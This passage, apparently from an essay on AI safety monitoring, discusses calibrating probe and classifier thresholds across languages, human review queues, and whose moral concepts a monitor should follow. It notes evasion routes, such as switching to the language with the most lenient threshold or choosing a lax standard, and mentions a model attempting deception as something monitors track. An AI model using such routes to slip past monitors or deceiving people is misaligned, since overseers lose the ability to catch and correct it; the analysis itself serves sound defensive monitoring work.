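Speakers of the second language get more false alarms, and speakers of the third get less protection. Moving the threshold to 2.83 for the second language and 1.83 for the third would restore the English rates in both languages.

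Setting one threshold on text from all languages together would not solve this. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which concerns detectors for hidden marks in machine-written text, compares such a global threshold with separate ones for each language. If the harmless texts in the example are split evenly between English and the second language, a global threshold of about 2.65 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% overall, but 0.4% for English and 1.6% for the second language.

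Shifts of this size occur in practice. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds set to flag 1% of one collection of harmless user messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. Differences between languages can be much larger. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested, with a threshold of 0.5, typically gave harmless cases a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

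Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found a similar fault in Perspective API, a Google service that news sites and social platforms used to score toxic comments. In their paper, *Toxic Bias*, German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, and their English translations had a median of 0.012. On average, a moderator using the same threshold would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in English. Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores after translation with the same program, which makes it less likely that the German scores fell because machine translation softened the insults. A few exact scores also recurred suspiciously often in German, which points to a fault in the classifier. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show how later versions behave.

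Some thresholds carry over from one language to another. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) studied software that detects when a person has finished speaking. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one language gave 3.5% to 6.5% in another, for all 20 language pairs tested. The end of a spoken turn is a very different target from a value, but the result shows why developers should measure the shift between languages before correcting for it.

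Setting a separate threshold takes more harmless text than one might expect. Suppose a developer uses the highest score among *m* harmless texts as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate will exceed a limit α only if all *m* texts happen to score below the level that a fraction α of harmless texts exceeds. The probability of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

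*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this formula to show that 95% confidence in a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. A 1% rate requires 299 per language, or almost 15,000 for 50 languages. Several hundred messages from one user would not count as independent, and someone still has to decide that each text is harmless by the relevant standard.

Such a threshold controls false alarms but may catch very little. In one of Gao's tests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 missed all 38 cases that contained unsafe behaviour when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* also argues that resetting a threshold, as Aziz and colleagues did, can exploit a weak leftover signal, so the improvement doesn't show that the model represents harm equally well in both languages.

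With separate thresholds, the monitor also has to identify the language. Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, has no obvious threshold, and someone trying to evade the monitor could switch to the language with the most lenient threshold.

### Sending disagreements to people

Developers already send uncertain cases to a more expensive check. Kramár and colleagues tested a system with two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Human reviewers cost far more than Flash, so the share of cases sent to them matters even more.

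That system checks for uncertainty, but two groups' readouts can disagree even when both are far from the threshold. A natural rule for partly overlapping concepts is therefore to send a case to a person whenever only one readout flags it. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule does the following in the two-feature example.

| Act | English readout | Chinese readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.81, flagged | 0.42, not flagged | Review |
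| Spitting | 0.11, not flagged | 0.70, flagged | Review |
| Both harmful and uncivil | 0.92, flagged | 1.12, flagged | Alarm |
| Neither | 0, not flagged | 0, not flagged | No action |

The rule sends both killing and spitting to review. It correctly identifies the two acts on which the groups differ, but gives them the same priority. If 100,000 conversations include 20 about killing someone and 2,000 about spitting, reviewers receive 2,020 conversations and need about 67 hours to read them at two minutes each. Only 1% of these conversations concern killing, and they wait in the same queue as the rest.

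Component scores can avoid the delay. Combining the two readouts gives killing a harm score of 1 and spitting a harm score of 0, so the developer can set an immediate alarm for harm scores above 0.8, which lets the 20 urgent cases skip the queue. The other 2,000 cases stay in the queue unless the developer decides that incivility alone doesn't need review, which would mean ignoring most of what Beijing students call *bu daode*.

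Human reviewers need instructions too, because a reviewer from Vancouver and one from Beijing will probably disagree about whether spitting is immoral, and the outcome will depend on who is on duty. Review helps when a person can see context that the probe missed, but when groups disagree about the concept itself, it only moves the decision from the probe to a reviewer.

### Whose concept should govern

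Native labels show how two groups use a word, but not which use a monitor should follow when the groups differ. That choice depends on the monitor's purpose and on who should have a say in it.

A developer could write one standard and apply it in every language. Outsiders could check the monitor against a single published definition, and nobody could get more lenient treatment by switching languages. This approach suits monitors of a model's own conduct, because a company that wants to know whether its model is deceiving people needs one definition of deception. If the model tries to deceive someone with a statement that turns out to be true, the company should still count it as attempted deception, even if the local word for lying doesn't cover it.

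A standard that looks neutral is usually based on one group's usage. If the developer takes "immoral" from English examples, the monitor will report to people in Beijing something other than what they call *bu daode*. A single standard can also treat speakers of the same language unequally. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labelled African American English offensive up to twice as often as other English.

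The alternative is to use the concept as the user's community understands it. Suppose a school in Beijing asks a model to point out *bu daode* conduct in pupils' stories, and a monitor checks whether the model does this well. The local meaning is clearly the right one here, and an English standard would produce mistakes. More generally, people affected by a monitor's errors have a good claim to help decide what counts as an error. Rozenfeld and colleagues likewise favor letting users choose and refine their rules over imposing a single universal policy.

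The right community is hard to identify because language is a poor proxy for culture. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing used the same Chinese word differently. Han and colleagues took Spain's answers as the local ones for Spanish, which is reasonable in an experiment, but most Spanish speakers live elsewhere. A Mexican user who asks for the emergency number needs 911, not Spain's 112. And a student from Beijing who writes in English may not have adopted the English concept of immorality.

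A user's location or background might predict usage better, but collecting that information intrudes on privacy, and guessing from it risks stereotyping. Letting users choose a standard avoids the guesswork, but it also lets someone who wants a lax monitor choose one.

Local standards may also excuse abuse. Suppose most people in a community would not apply their word for cruelty to a husband who hits his wife. A monitor built from their labels would not flag the violence, and the people it failed to protect might have had little influence on the labels. The problem also arises in familiar communities. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

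Part of this objection comes from confusing the meaning of a word with approval of an act. The Beijing students who did not call killing *bu daode* all still called it wrong. A developer can use native speakers' labels as evidence of what a word means without assuming that every act outside the word is permissible. The objection still holds when people in the community do approve of the abuse, because more accurate labels would then only reproduce their approval.

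A monitor can avoid some of these disputes by tracking a concept's components, such as a serious risk of injury or an attempt to give the user a false belief, however each language's words group them. American and Chinese participants agreed far more about which acts were harmful than about which were immoral or *bu daode*. Americans and Mopan speakers disagreed about whether the wife in Danziger's story had told a lie, but both could agree that she had passed on a false belief.

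Someone still has to choose the components and decide how much harm is too much. English speakers writing the list might omit respect, which was central to the Mongolian answers. If Gray and Pratt are right that culture shapes what people perceive as harmful, even judgments of harm are not completely neutral.

A developer could combine the approaches by setting fixed limits on a few severe components in every language and using local weights for everything else. Local usage could then add to the protection against severe harm but not reduce it. In the two-feature example, killing would trigger an alarm in every language because of its harm score. The monitor would report spitting as *bu daode* to a user in Beijing but not as immoral to one in Vancouver.

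Casual sex and disrespect to parents would be harder to place, because the groups disagreed sharply about both and neither obviously crosses a limit on severe harm. For these cases, the developer would have to state whose judgment the monitor follows and give the people it affects a way to challenge that choice.
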